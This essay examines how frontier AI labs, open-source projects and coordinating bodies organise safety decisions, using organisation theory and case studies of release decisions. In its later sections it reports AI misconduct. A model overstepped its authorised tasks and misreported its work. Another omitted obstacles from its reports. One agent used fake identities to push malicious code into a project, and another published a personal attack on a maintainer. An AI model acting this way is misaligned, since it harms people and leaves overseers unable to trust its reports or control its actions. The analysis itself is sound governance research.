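# How frontier AI labs are organised and how they coordinate on safety

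## What hierarchies and networks are, and why moving information strains both

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. Training such a model creates safety work, which here means testing what the model can do, deciding whether to release it, protecting its parameters (the numbers that training produces, which amount to the model itself) from theft, responding when something goes wrong, and researching better safeguards.

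Much of this work happens inside a few large companies, where staff report to managers and managers report to executives and a board. Some happens in open-source communities, whose members mostly have no common employer and build on and probe models that anyone may download. Some happens in bodies that link rival companies, such as the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which large developers share safety information. People disagree about whether the final say should belong to one authority, many authorities, or an outside body with power over the labs. Their arguments depend on ideas about how organisations handle information, most of which predate AI companies by decades.

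### Hierarchy, network, polycentric arrangement

In a hierarchy, decisions and reports pass up and down a line of superiors, and one person or board has the last word. Burns and Stalker (1961), in *The Management of Innovation*, ask when an employee counts as late. The rule book does not settle it, so the boss decides. This is petty, but it is quick and takes little effort, which is a large part of the appeal of having a boss. A superior can let subordinates decide a great deal, but Freeland and Zuckerman (2018), in *Problems and Promise of Hierarchy*, describe such rights as "loaned, not owned", a phrase they take from Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*. On this view, formal authority stays at the top because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision.

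A network consists of independent people or organisations that cooperate through direct ties, without a common superior. Scott and Davis define a network more broadly, as any set of nodes with ties between them, but that definition would include a company's reporting chart and so would not distinguish networks from hierarchies. In film-making, for example, a production company, a camera-hire firm and an effects studio might work together on one picture, though none of them employs the others. *Organization as strategy* (1993) describes the film industry's shift from integrated production towards cooperation among independent organisations.

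Powell (1990), in *Neither Market nor Hierarchy*, contrasts this form with both markets and hierarchies. Its mark is "reciprocal patterns of communication and exchange", and he finds it in craft and high-technology industries, among other places. Membership has a price. In a passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *Forms of Economic Organization*, Powell writes that the parties give up the right to pursue their own interests "at the expense of others". That is a lot to ask of competitors, and a network has no superior who could hold them to it. Nor do closer ties always help. Uzzi (1996) found that apparel firms organised in networks had better chances of survival than firms that kept one another at arm's length, but only up to a threshold, past which the effect reversed. (Survival in the clothing trade is a long way from safety in AI, so the finding is suggestive at best.)

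A polycentric arrangement has several partly independent centres of decision that watch and limit one another. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren applied the idea to cities in 1961. Ostrom recalls in *Polycentricity* that they had in mind metropolitan areas with many formally independent centres. Their definition, which Tufts University's *Polycentrism* reproduces, says that the centres compete, make contracts, cooperate, or turn to a central mechanism when they cannot settle a conflict. Aligica and Tarko add in *Polycentricity* that the centres operate under an overarching set of rules, which a bare network may lack.

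Allen (2013) distinguishes polycentricity from delegation by the source of authority. In a polycentric system, no centre gets its authority from another that could take it back. A lab whose chief executive gives the safety team a veto, but could cancel it, therefore still has one centre. McGinnis also quotes the 1961 paper's warning that whether formally independent centres actually function independently is an empirical question. Three labs that all relied on the same outside tester, for example, would be less independent than they looked.

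An example from the Schumacher Center for a New Economics shows why someone might want several centres of authority. Suppose each policy change in a string of coastal fisheries has a one in ten chance of failing. If a single agency is in charge, a failure affects the whole coast. If three independent authorities each manage a stretch, they rarely all fail at once. The essay puts the chance of that at 1 in 100, but it is actually 1 in 1,000 (0.1³), which makes the example stronger. However, the chance that at least one authority fails rises from 10% to about 27% (1 − 0.9³). This hardly matters for fisheries, because a bad rule damages only its own stretch of coast. For AI, it depends on the failure. A clumsy safeguard annoys one lab's customers, but a dangerous model whose parameters get out can harm everyone, however careful the other labs were.

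### Structure and the pace of change

Burns and Stalker argued that which arrangement works better depends on how fast technology and the market are changing. Their "mechanistic" form suits stable conditions. It has precisely defined jobs, instructions that go down the line, and knowledge of the whole only at the top. Their "organic" form suits changing conditions, which keep producing problems that nobody's job description covers. People redefine their tasks as they go and talk across the organisation, mostly to exchange information and advice. Whoever knows most about a problem takes the lead on it. An organic firm still has seniors and juniors and a single employer, so it is a hierarchy that works in many ways like a network, rather than a network in Powell's sense.

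A design engineer told Burns and Stalker how the mechanistic form can go wrong. Designers hand a finished design to production, which is then responsible for it. Faults later arise from features the designers had thought unimportant. By then the designers are working on something else, and they treat news of the fault as an annoyance caused by someone who can't do his job. The same could happen between a research team and a product team.

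The organic form has drawbacks too. According to the book, its managers are often chronically anxious as they try to work out what they should be doing, and many want their work more clearly defined. Burns and Stalker were also careful not to recommend the form for every firm. They saw the two forms as ends of a scale, thought a firm may well use both at once, and held that there is "no optimum type of management system".

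The idea is old and well known, but the evidence for it is patchy. *Examining Organic and Mechanistic Structures* (Kessler, Nixon and Nord, 2017) reviewed the empirical studies and found that researchers had measured the two forms inconsistently, so their results are hard to combine. A Rutgers University page on knowledge-focused enterprises lists well-documented weaknesses of bureaucracy, such as restricted communication and poor cooperation between units. According to the page, adaptive teams are also still poorly understood, because most studies look at individual jobs or at small, stable teams inside clear hierarchies.

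*Organization Design* (Galbraith, 1974) offers a mechanism for the pattern by treating structure as a way of processing information. Galbraith started from Herbert Simon's point that people can process only so much information. Managers can settle most of a predictable task beforehand with rules, but a less predictable task produces exceptions, and each one goes to a superior with a broader view. This works as long as exceptions are rare. As uncertainty grows, more of them arrive than the superior can handle, and the backlog becomes a problem in itself. The organisation can then reduce the information it needs, by leaving slack in its schedules or by giving a unit everything it requires to work alone. Or it can try to move more information, through better reporting systems or by letting people settle matters directly with peers in other units.

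More data will not always help, however. Daft and Lengel (1986) distinguish uncertainty, which extra data can reduce, from equivocality, where the same data support conflicting interpretations. Suppose a model behaves well in a safety test but also writes that it is probably being tested. Running the test another thousand times would give a more precise pass rate, but people at the lab would still have to debate what it means.

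### The right to decide and the power to decide

Suppose a lab's board has the right to stop any release. A launch is due on Monday, and on Thursday the board receives a short summary in which the research team reports that the model stayed below every danger threshold. The team doesn't mention that it ran the most worrying test on an earlier version, or that two of its members suspect the current version would do worse. Nobody has lied, but the board sees no reason to object and approves the launch. Although the board had the formal authority, the team in effect made the decision when it wrote the summary.

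Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. In their model, a principal (here the board) and an agent (the team) each put effort into finding out which of several projects is any good. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. An informed principal picks her favourite project, worth B to her. If only the agent is informed, she accepts his proposal, which is worth αB to her on average; α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his choice serves her aims. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. Before the cost of her effort, the principal can therefore expect

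E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B.

For example, if E = 0.2 and e = 0.9, the board decides on its own knowledge in 20% of cases. In another 72% (0.8 × 0.9), it approves whatever the team proposes, even though it has full formal authority in every case.

The board, which is the principal in the model, could respond by investigating more, but this would discourage the agent from finding things out. The agent's reward for doing so is (1 − E)·b, where E is how often the principal steps in and b is the agent's benefit from getting his own way. By contrast, a principal with too many subordinates, or too little time before the decision, investigates less and approves more proposals without checking them.

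Formal authority also affects what people report. If a subordinate's aims are far enough from a superior's, the subordinate may withhold information, because a better-informed superior is more likely to overrule them. If their aims are close, formal authority can encourage reporting instead.

In the basic model, the uninformed principal signs because the agent's proposals never hurt her. This assumption fits AI badly, because a release can hurt. Aghion and Tirole treat a variant in a footnote, where one of the projects would bring a loss. If the evidence is hard, meaning that the other side can verify it, even an ignorant principal can refuse to sign until the agent produces evidence that rules out the bad project. So a veto is useful even to a board that understands little about the tests, provided somebody can show it evidence it can check. A score on a fixed test might qualify, but the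 two researchers' suspicion, which was the information that mattered, would not.

Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal may stop the work later, at a cost, which she will do only when the stakes exceed that cost. A lab can use this arrangement for a model on its own servers, which it can switch off, but not for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, because no one can recall the copies.

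### Fluid information

Much of the information people need about the safety of a frontier model is fluid, meaning that it changes quickly, is spread among many holders, and passes between them whether or not anyone intends it to. This working definition combines difficulties that organisation theory mostly treats separately, and there is no agreed way to measure how fluid a piece of information is.

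The first problem is that information goes out of date. A test result describes one version of a model, with one set of tools, on one day. In a hierarchy, the report takes time to reach the board, and engineers may have changed the model by the time the board rules on it. News can travel faster through a network, but no one there is responsible for withdrawing outdated reports, so two members may act on different versions of the same finding.

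Information scattered among several people causes a different problem. One tester knows a way around a safeguard, a security engineer has seen some odd logins, and a customer has complained about strange output. None of this looks alarming until someone puts the pieces together. In a hierarchy, the pieces could meet at the top, but managers at each layer shorten the message on its way up, and staff who expect to be overruled may never send it. In a network, the people who hold the pieces can talk directly. The commentary that P2P Foundation reproduces credits Powell with the point that networks may be especially good at gathering and processing information. But the tester and the engineer still need some connection to each other, and if they work for rival companies, they have reasons to keep quiet.

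Information also leaks. Employees change jobs, researchers publish, and a competitor can train its own model on the outputs of another lab's model, which transfers part of that model's ability (this is called distillation). A hierarchy can slow leaks by dividing its staff into compartments, but this leaves its own people less well informed. A network's ties exist to pass information on, so stopping the leaks would mean cutting the ties. A detailed account of how a safeguard fails is also useful to both defenders and attackers.

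This problem affects the five kinds of safety-relevant work differently, and they may well need different structures. In an emergency, someone has to be able to order a system switched off without calling a meeting, which favours a short chain of command. Security favours narrow access. Research on safeguards is much closer to Burns and Stalker's changing conditions, where the person who knows most should lead. Testing probably benefits from people whose pay does not depend on the launch. Release decisions are harder to organise because they need knowledge from many people who can speak freely, and then one person or body with the authority to say no and enough time to read what those people wrote. All this is inference from general theory, and a particular lab could turn out differently.

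## How the large AI developers are organised inside

At every large AI developer, a chief executive or founder runs the company and can settle most disputes among staff. The companies differ in who has authority over that person and in whether anyone else can halt a release. Outsiders probably know most about OpenAI, because two state attorneys general negotiated over its restructuring and one of its directors testified in court during a lawsuit.

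### Who controls the companies

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, since October 2025. A public benefit corporation has a legal duty to advance a stated mission and to consider people other than its shareholders. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the Group, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation has control despite its minority stake because special voting rights let it appoint all of the Group's directors and replace them at any time.

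The Foundation is therefore formally a second decision-making body, since the company's executives can't take its powers away. But when its directors oversee the company's board, they are mostly overseeing themselves, because all of them except Zico Kolter also joined the Group's board at the restructuring. OpenAI defended this overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and attends the Group's board as a non-voting observer.

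OpenAI had promised to name, within a year, a second director who would sit on the Foundation's board but not the Group's. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, complained that OpenAI had not yet done so. OpenAI had instead added two people to both boards, and each runs a company that is a sizeable OpenAI customer. OpenAI Foundation has since announced that Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, is joining its board and the safety committee. He will be only an observer on the Group's board, so he appears to be the promised second director. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

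Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its equivalent of the Foundation is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change this arrangement without the trustees' consent, so the trust can outvote investors, but perhaps only when they disagree among themselves.

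The other large American developers have nothing comparable. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of the shareholder votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company xAI in 2026.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, is reportedly flatter. Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his researchers could use the company's training computers without asking anyone, and could recruit any colleague who liked their idea. This is close to what Burns and Stalker called an organic firm. However, Liang was describing his own company, when it was much less famous, and he was discussing how people start research, so we can learn little from his account about who could stop a release.

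| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who can overrule a safety objection | Main published material |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation | The chief executive or a delegate, whom the Foundation's board can reverse | Preparedness Framework, Frontier Governance Framework, test reports on each major model |
| Anthropic | The trust (a majority) and shareholders | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 rules | Responsible Scaling Policy, test reports on each major model |
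| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders | Google's executives | Frontier Safety Framework, model cards |
| Meta | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding most votes | Meta's executives, and finally Zuckerberg | A frontier AI framework |
| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders, with Musk in control | Musk | A risk management framework |
| DeepSeek | Its owners, chiefly Liang | Presumably Liang | Technical reports and model parameters |

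### A release decision at OpenAI

A safety framework is a lab's published set of rules on which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

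Before OpenAI releases a new model, staff start by running automated tests on a version that almost never refuses and has the best available tools, because an attacker would try to get past refusals and would have good tools too. They compare the scores with levels that OpenAI set beforehand. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since somebody may later find a better way to draw them out. The staff who write up the results in a Capabilities Report can't block the release, but they can influence the people who read the report.

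The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, is the first to read the report on a model's capabilities. It can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or an assessment by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. The group may then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest others.

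All of this is advice. The group does settle whether a borderline model falls under the framework at all, but it cannot block a release. OpenAI spells out that leadership can decide without the group's participation, and that the group has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints its members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when it needs one. An adviser who objected too often could find that nobody renewed the appointment. (There is no public evidence that this has happened.)

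The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, is the first person who can stop the release. This person decides whether to go ahead and may accept any remaining risk. Above them, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware strengthened this last step. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee can require changes to reduce risk, including halting the release. The company's directors must also consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profit, when they decide on safety and security. OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell how far the committee's approval right extends.

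Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that it had met no pushback. His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee has used its power, but outsiders don't know which models he meant or what worried the committee. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company.

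When the board learns of a problem also matters. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes a passage from the framework's first version, from 2023, in which OpenAI planned for the advisory group to send all its reports to leadership and the board at the same time. Under the 2025 version, the committee has "visibility into processes" and can require reports. OpenAI may still send the board everything, but it no longer commits to doing so, and a director who has to ask for a report must first suspect a reason to ask. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board keeps its formal authority while some real authority moves to the people who choose what it sees.

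### How the rules worked for GPT-6 Astra

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet written that standard and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a model called Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI gave a second reason for caution in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026): its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. By then, OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was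 holding back its largest planned run, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The release began two days later.

OpenAI did have evidence of how Astra behaved. In one test, its staff gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets that were off limits. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The company also limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. But it had not updated the framework, and Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards when it should have drawn them from a standard it had already written.

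I would put the objection more narrowly than they do.

OpenAI could answer that it had specified its safeguards by the time it declared Astra Critical, even if it did so in a blog post. But the company both chose the tests and judged which results were good enough, and the board had no written Critical standard to compare the results with.

### Anthropic's path

Under the versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force during 2025, staff tested the model and wrote a report on its capabilities, and a second report on safeguards if it needed stronger ones. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a named member of staff whose job was to see that the company followed the policy, received the reports and decided whether to go ahead. Internal and external experts could only advise. If the two decided to go ahead, they first had to share the decision and the reports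 with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Anthropic's safety officer shared in the decision, whereas OpenAI's advisory group can only make recommendations. Anthropic's board also received the papers without having to ask, but the policy gave the trust no veto over a particular release. The trustees' power lies in choosing directors, which is a slow way to stop a launch. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, weakening its pledge to pause, so some details of the 2025 process may no longer apply.

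Developers have options between releasing a model and withholding it. Anthropic held back a model called Mythos in April 2026 because it was so good at finding software flaws, then released a derived version under tighter restrictions in June, according to Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved in some ways and gave up less easily on hard tasks, but also tried to use external tools when doing so could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking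 back and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original news report did not name the evaluations. OpenAI has not released the scores that accompanied Jain's explanation or the level needed to pass.

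It is also unclear who made the decision. Under the framework, it belonged to the chief executive or a delegate. The advisory group may have recommended against release, and leadership may have agreed. Jain's team may have raised the problem and everyone else conceded before a formal vote, in which case the team had the real authority. Or the Foundation's committee may have intervened. The public facts fit all three possibilities, which have quite different implications for how well OpenAI's checks work.

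OpenAI may have held GPT-6.1 Astra back under a product standard separate from the framework. The framework does ask for safeguards against a misaligned model, and OpenAI can meet that requirement partly by showing that the model follows instructions and rarely deceives. GPT-6.1 Astra might have failed to show this. But Jain spoke more generally of a very high bar for models that reach users.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit for abandoning a flagship launch the day before its annual developer conference. He objects to the "seemingly unilateral" way a private company made the choice, since the company earns money from having the best model on the market and a rival might choose differently. He also reports that OpenAI will keep using the same base model for later versions while it works on the faults.

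OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's test report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performs much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This seems related to one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. It may be much milder, but nobody outside OpenAI can check without the GPT-6.1 scores.

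### Central safety teams and safety staff in product teams

Safety staff can work within a product team or in a central safety team. If a product team wants its coding agent to install software without asking the user, a safety engineer in that team can object before anyone has written the code. But her manager wants to ship the feature that week and also decides on her promotion. A reviewer in a central safety team has a different manager and can apply the same standard to every product, but he may not learn of the feature until three weeks later, from a form that the product team filled in.

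A company can use both arrangements. OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that write usage policies, watch how models behave in production, act against misuse and pass what they learn back to "upstream" safety teams. This division helps only if the upstream teams get those lessons in time to change the next model. Burns and Stalker's design engineer complained about the same handover problem.

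OpenAI has reorganised its central teams several times. In May 2024 it dissolved the Superalignment team after both of the team's leaders left. OpenAI had set up the team less than a year earlier to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. In February 2026 it disbanded the Mission Alignment team, whose job was largely to explain the company's mission to staff and the public.

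Of these three teams, only Superalignment was mainly a technical research team, and OpenAI moved many of the teams' members to other groups, so the changes were not three cuts to the same work. The moves might have helped if they put safety researchers closer to the models, but they did damage if the researchers lost their computing power and their say over what to study. To judge the effect, an outsider would need to know how many people still do the work, what resources they have and who evaluates them.

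Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's previous head of safety systems announced days before the attack on Hugging Face that he was leaving. But the post survived, and Jain explained the GPT-6.1 decision to the press. This is some evidence that a central team is useful, since a safety engineer inside the ChatGPT team would have found it harder to announce that ChatGPT's next model wasn't good enough.

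### What the companies have committed to in writing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies on each of 65 weighted criteria, with quotations and reasons for every score. The criteria are adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Governance means who decides, who challenges the decision and who checks that the company did what it promised.

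Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low, though the companies were compared with industries that have had decades to practise. A company could score 54%, three times the median, just by matching the highest-scoring company on each criterion.

The gap was widest on governance, where the median score was 20% and combining the companies' best answers would give 75%. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying one another. For example, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, but Anthropic got 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, in which staff independently check whether the company follows its own rules.

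Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies hedge their largest commitments, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and often leave it unclear who has the final say or a veto. OpenAI's framework is fairly clear about who has the final say, but it lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but if several companies have such clauses, each can cite another's lower standard, and Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could slip across the industry.

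The scores measure what companies wrote down, and the assessment lists among its limitations that practice may differ. A company would score well for a good document even if it ignored it, and badly for a short one even if it was careful in practice. The assessment also predates the changes of 2026.

One of those changes was a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to show how its practices fit Californian and European law. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation, but Not For Private Gain considers the new document a watered-down version of it. For instance, the new document leaves out the commitment to stop development at the Critical threshold, and it applies largely to models that OpenAI releases rather than those it uses internally. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the new framework, so if the critics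 are right, OpenAI's strongest promises are in the document with the weaker legal backing.

### AI agents in the research teams

AI systems now do some of the research. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for self-improvement, according to the test report that thezvi quotes. OpenAI defines that threshold as an improvement over 2024 equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. A researcher still directs the assistant, but would not need to at the Critical threshold, which OpenAI defines as fully automated AI research.

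Models have also begun to supervise the training of other models. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its first model for which other models played a significant role in that supervision, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

A model that does research could affect release decisions at their first step, testing. In the GPT-6.2 report, OpenAI warns that such a model could alter test code or results, or mislead researchers about an experiment, and that this work might look ordinary enough to pass human review. The advisory group, the chief executive and the board all rely on reports based on those tests. If an agent had skewed the results, they could all follow the procedure correctly and still approve a model they would otherwise have stopped.

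## How open-source AI communities are organised

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. People now use the term for AI projects that are organised in very different ways. In much of open-source AI, nobody has the authority of a lab's chief executive, who can cancel a release because the people who would carry it out work for the company.

Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral have released open-weight models, but they develop them in private. Outsiders can't propose changes to DeepSeek's next model or sit in on the tests, and the release decision goes through its management hierarchy, as at other companies. Once a model is released, outsiders can study and alter their own copies.

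Collectives work in the open from the start. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a volunteer group on the chat service Discord and trained its models on donated computing time. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that EleutherAI was the only non-corporate developer of large language models outside China until the BigScience workshop started in 2021.

Companies and collectives both rely on shared infrastructure. Most developers of open models publish them on the Hub, a website run by the company Hugging Face. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit, hosts software projects including PyTorch, which many AI researchers use to build and train models.

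### BigScience, 2021–2022

BigScience was a temporary collaboration that trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, and released it in July 2022. Newer models outperformed BLOOM long ago, but its makers wrote an unusually frank account of how they worked.

BigScience grew out of talks between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and GENCI and IDRIS, the two French public bodies responsible for the Jean Zay supercomputer. In February 2021, the project applied for 5 million processor hours on Jean Zay. The grant covered the computing, and nearly everything else depended on volunteers.

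*BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) describes how the project's participants divided the work. They began with ten working groups and ended with 30, on subjects such as data, engineering, evaluation and law. Each group had chairs who coordinated its work, and members could join several groups so that they could share news between them. Before making a decision, participants tried to resolve the concerns of everyone it affected and everyone who knew the subject.

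BigScience's *Organization* describes two steering committees. The scientific committee consisted of everyone who had helped start the project, about 260 people, and could only advise. The other committee represented those with a stake in the supercomputer. With a two-thirds vote, it could veto plans for how BigScience used the machine and what data passed through it. This gave BigScience a second decision-making body, but because the veto covered the use of the machine, it is unclear whether the committee could have blocked the release of a finished model.

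Few BigScience participants used the supercomputer. BigScience's *On the collaborative task and the compute facilities usage* explains that users needed a fixed internet address in France and had to pass a government background check, which could take months and could not be appealed. More than 1,200 people registered for the project, and Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions from 365 of them.

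The grant also set the timetable. Ideally, the data groups would have settled how to govern the data, then chosen sources, then prepared and analysed the text. Because the training data had to be ready when the machine was, they did much of this work at the same time, with mixed results. When consensus was too slow for a deadline, Hugging Face often assigned its own resources to the problem. Two of its employees also managed the programme, and most discussion took place on its chat system. Akiki and colleagues think it "far from certain" that the project would have achieved as much without this help. BigScience had very little formal hierarchy, but Hugging Face probably held much of the real authority.

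In a survey at the end, participants rated communication within their groups highly and communication between groups much lower. Most of their suggestions for next time included a bit more direction. Only 24 people replied, presumably some of the more enthusiastic participants, so their complaints carry a little more weight.

Akiki and colleagues concede that a much smaller team could have trained a multilingual model. The extra people were brought in to add languages, disciplines and scrutiny, but they also made the project harder to plan.

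### How a change gets into shared software

BigScience ended when it had built its model, whereas a software project has to keep accepting changes for years, often from strangers. One such project is PyTorch, which Meta developed and handed to the Linux Foundation in 2022. The foundation handles matters such as money and trademarks, and leaves technical decisions to maintainers, the people with the right to accept changes. They hold this right as individuals, so a maintainer who changes employer can keep it.

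Anyone can submit a pull request, which is a public proposal to change the project's code. After automated tests run, a maintainer who knows that part of the code reads the change, asks questions, may request revisions, and accepts or rejects it. Disagreements can go to a small group of core maintainers, whose lead can settle them. An accepted change doesn't reach most users until the next release. To prepare a release, maintainers copy the code, accept only fixes to that copy, publish a trial version, and publish the final version if no serious problems appear.

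Open-source AI communities have a small hierarchy inside a network. Maintainers can reject code from outside contributors but can't give them orders, and anyone who dislikes a decision may copy the project and develop it separately.

Maintainers' time is the weak point of open-source projects. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) is by a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. He reports that AI coding agents have produced a surge of poor contributions, which reviewers struggle to keep up with. Matplotlib now requires each contribution to involve a human who can show that they understand the change. When he closed an agent's pull request under this rule, the agent published an article attacking his character. Volunteers who expect such attacks may well review less or give in sooner.

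### Two attempts to get past a maintainer

xz Utils is a compression tool that most versions of Linux include. For years, one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, did nearly all the work. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful changes. In 2022, other accounts, which now look like inventions, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share the job. He eventually did. By early 2024, Jia Tan could publish releases and put a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers, in two of them.

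Maintainer review offered little protection by then, because Jia Tan had become a maintainer. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer with no role in the project, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long and traced the delay to xz. Linux distributors withdrew the releases before they reached most users.

In July 2026, an AI agent tried something similar in a matter of days. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was running a hacking exercise with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that in 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations without permission. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press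 for its approval.

AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the code. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, a Reuters story, adds that the first person to object was Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas. He found the project, a network scanner called myNetwork, while building a portfolio after more than 20 internship rejections. He posted a warning. The agent's account replied that the change was harmless, and a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany, agreed. Demir wondered whether he was accusing someone unfairly, checked with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and stood by his warning. The project's creator then rejected the change "for security reasons".

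The maintainer had the authority to refuse the code, and a passer-by supplied the information. Freund was also a passer-by. Both could investigate without permission because the code was public, which is an advantage over a closed product, but neither had been assigned to do so. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

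A maintainer working alone is also easy to outnumber. In both cases, he received the same request from several accounts that seemed to belong to different people, and he had no quick way to tell that the accounts were coordinated. A second maintainer with an equal say would help, unless that person is malicious, as Jia Tan was.

These two cases can't show how often review fails, since backdoors that nobody notices go unreported. They also involve code, which a careful person can read, whereas nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its 176 billion parameters. Someone checking an open-weight model has to test its behaviour, and can easily miss a fault that appears only in unusual circumstances.

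### How many people work on the models

The argument that openness brings many reviewers depends on people looking at the models. Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024), in *The AI Community Building the Future?*, analysed activity on the Hugging Face Hub using data from October 2023, when the Hub held 348,181 public models. Fewer than 1% of the models accounted for 80% of downloads, and 71% had no downloads at all. On 84% of the models, nobody had started a discussion. About 87% had a single contributor, and 89% of the roughly 100,000 developers had never contributed to the same model as anyone else.

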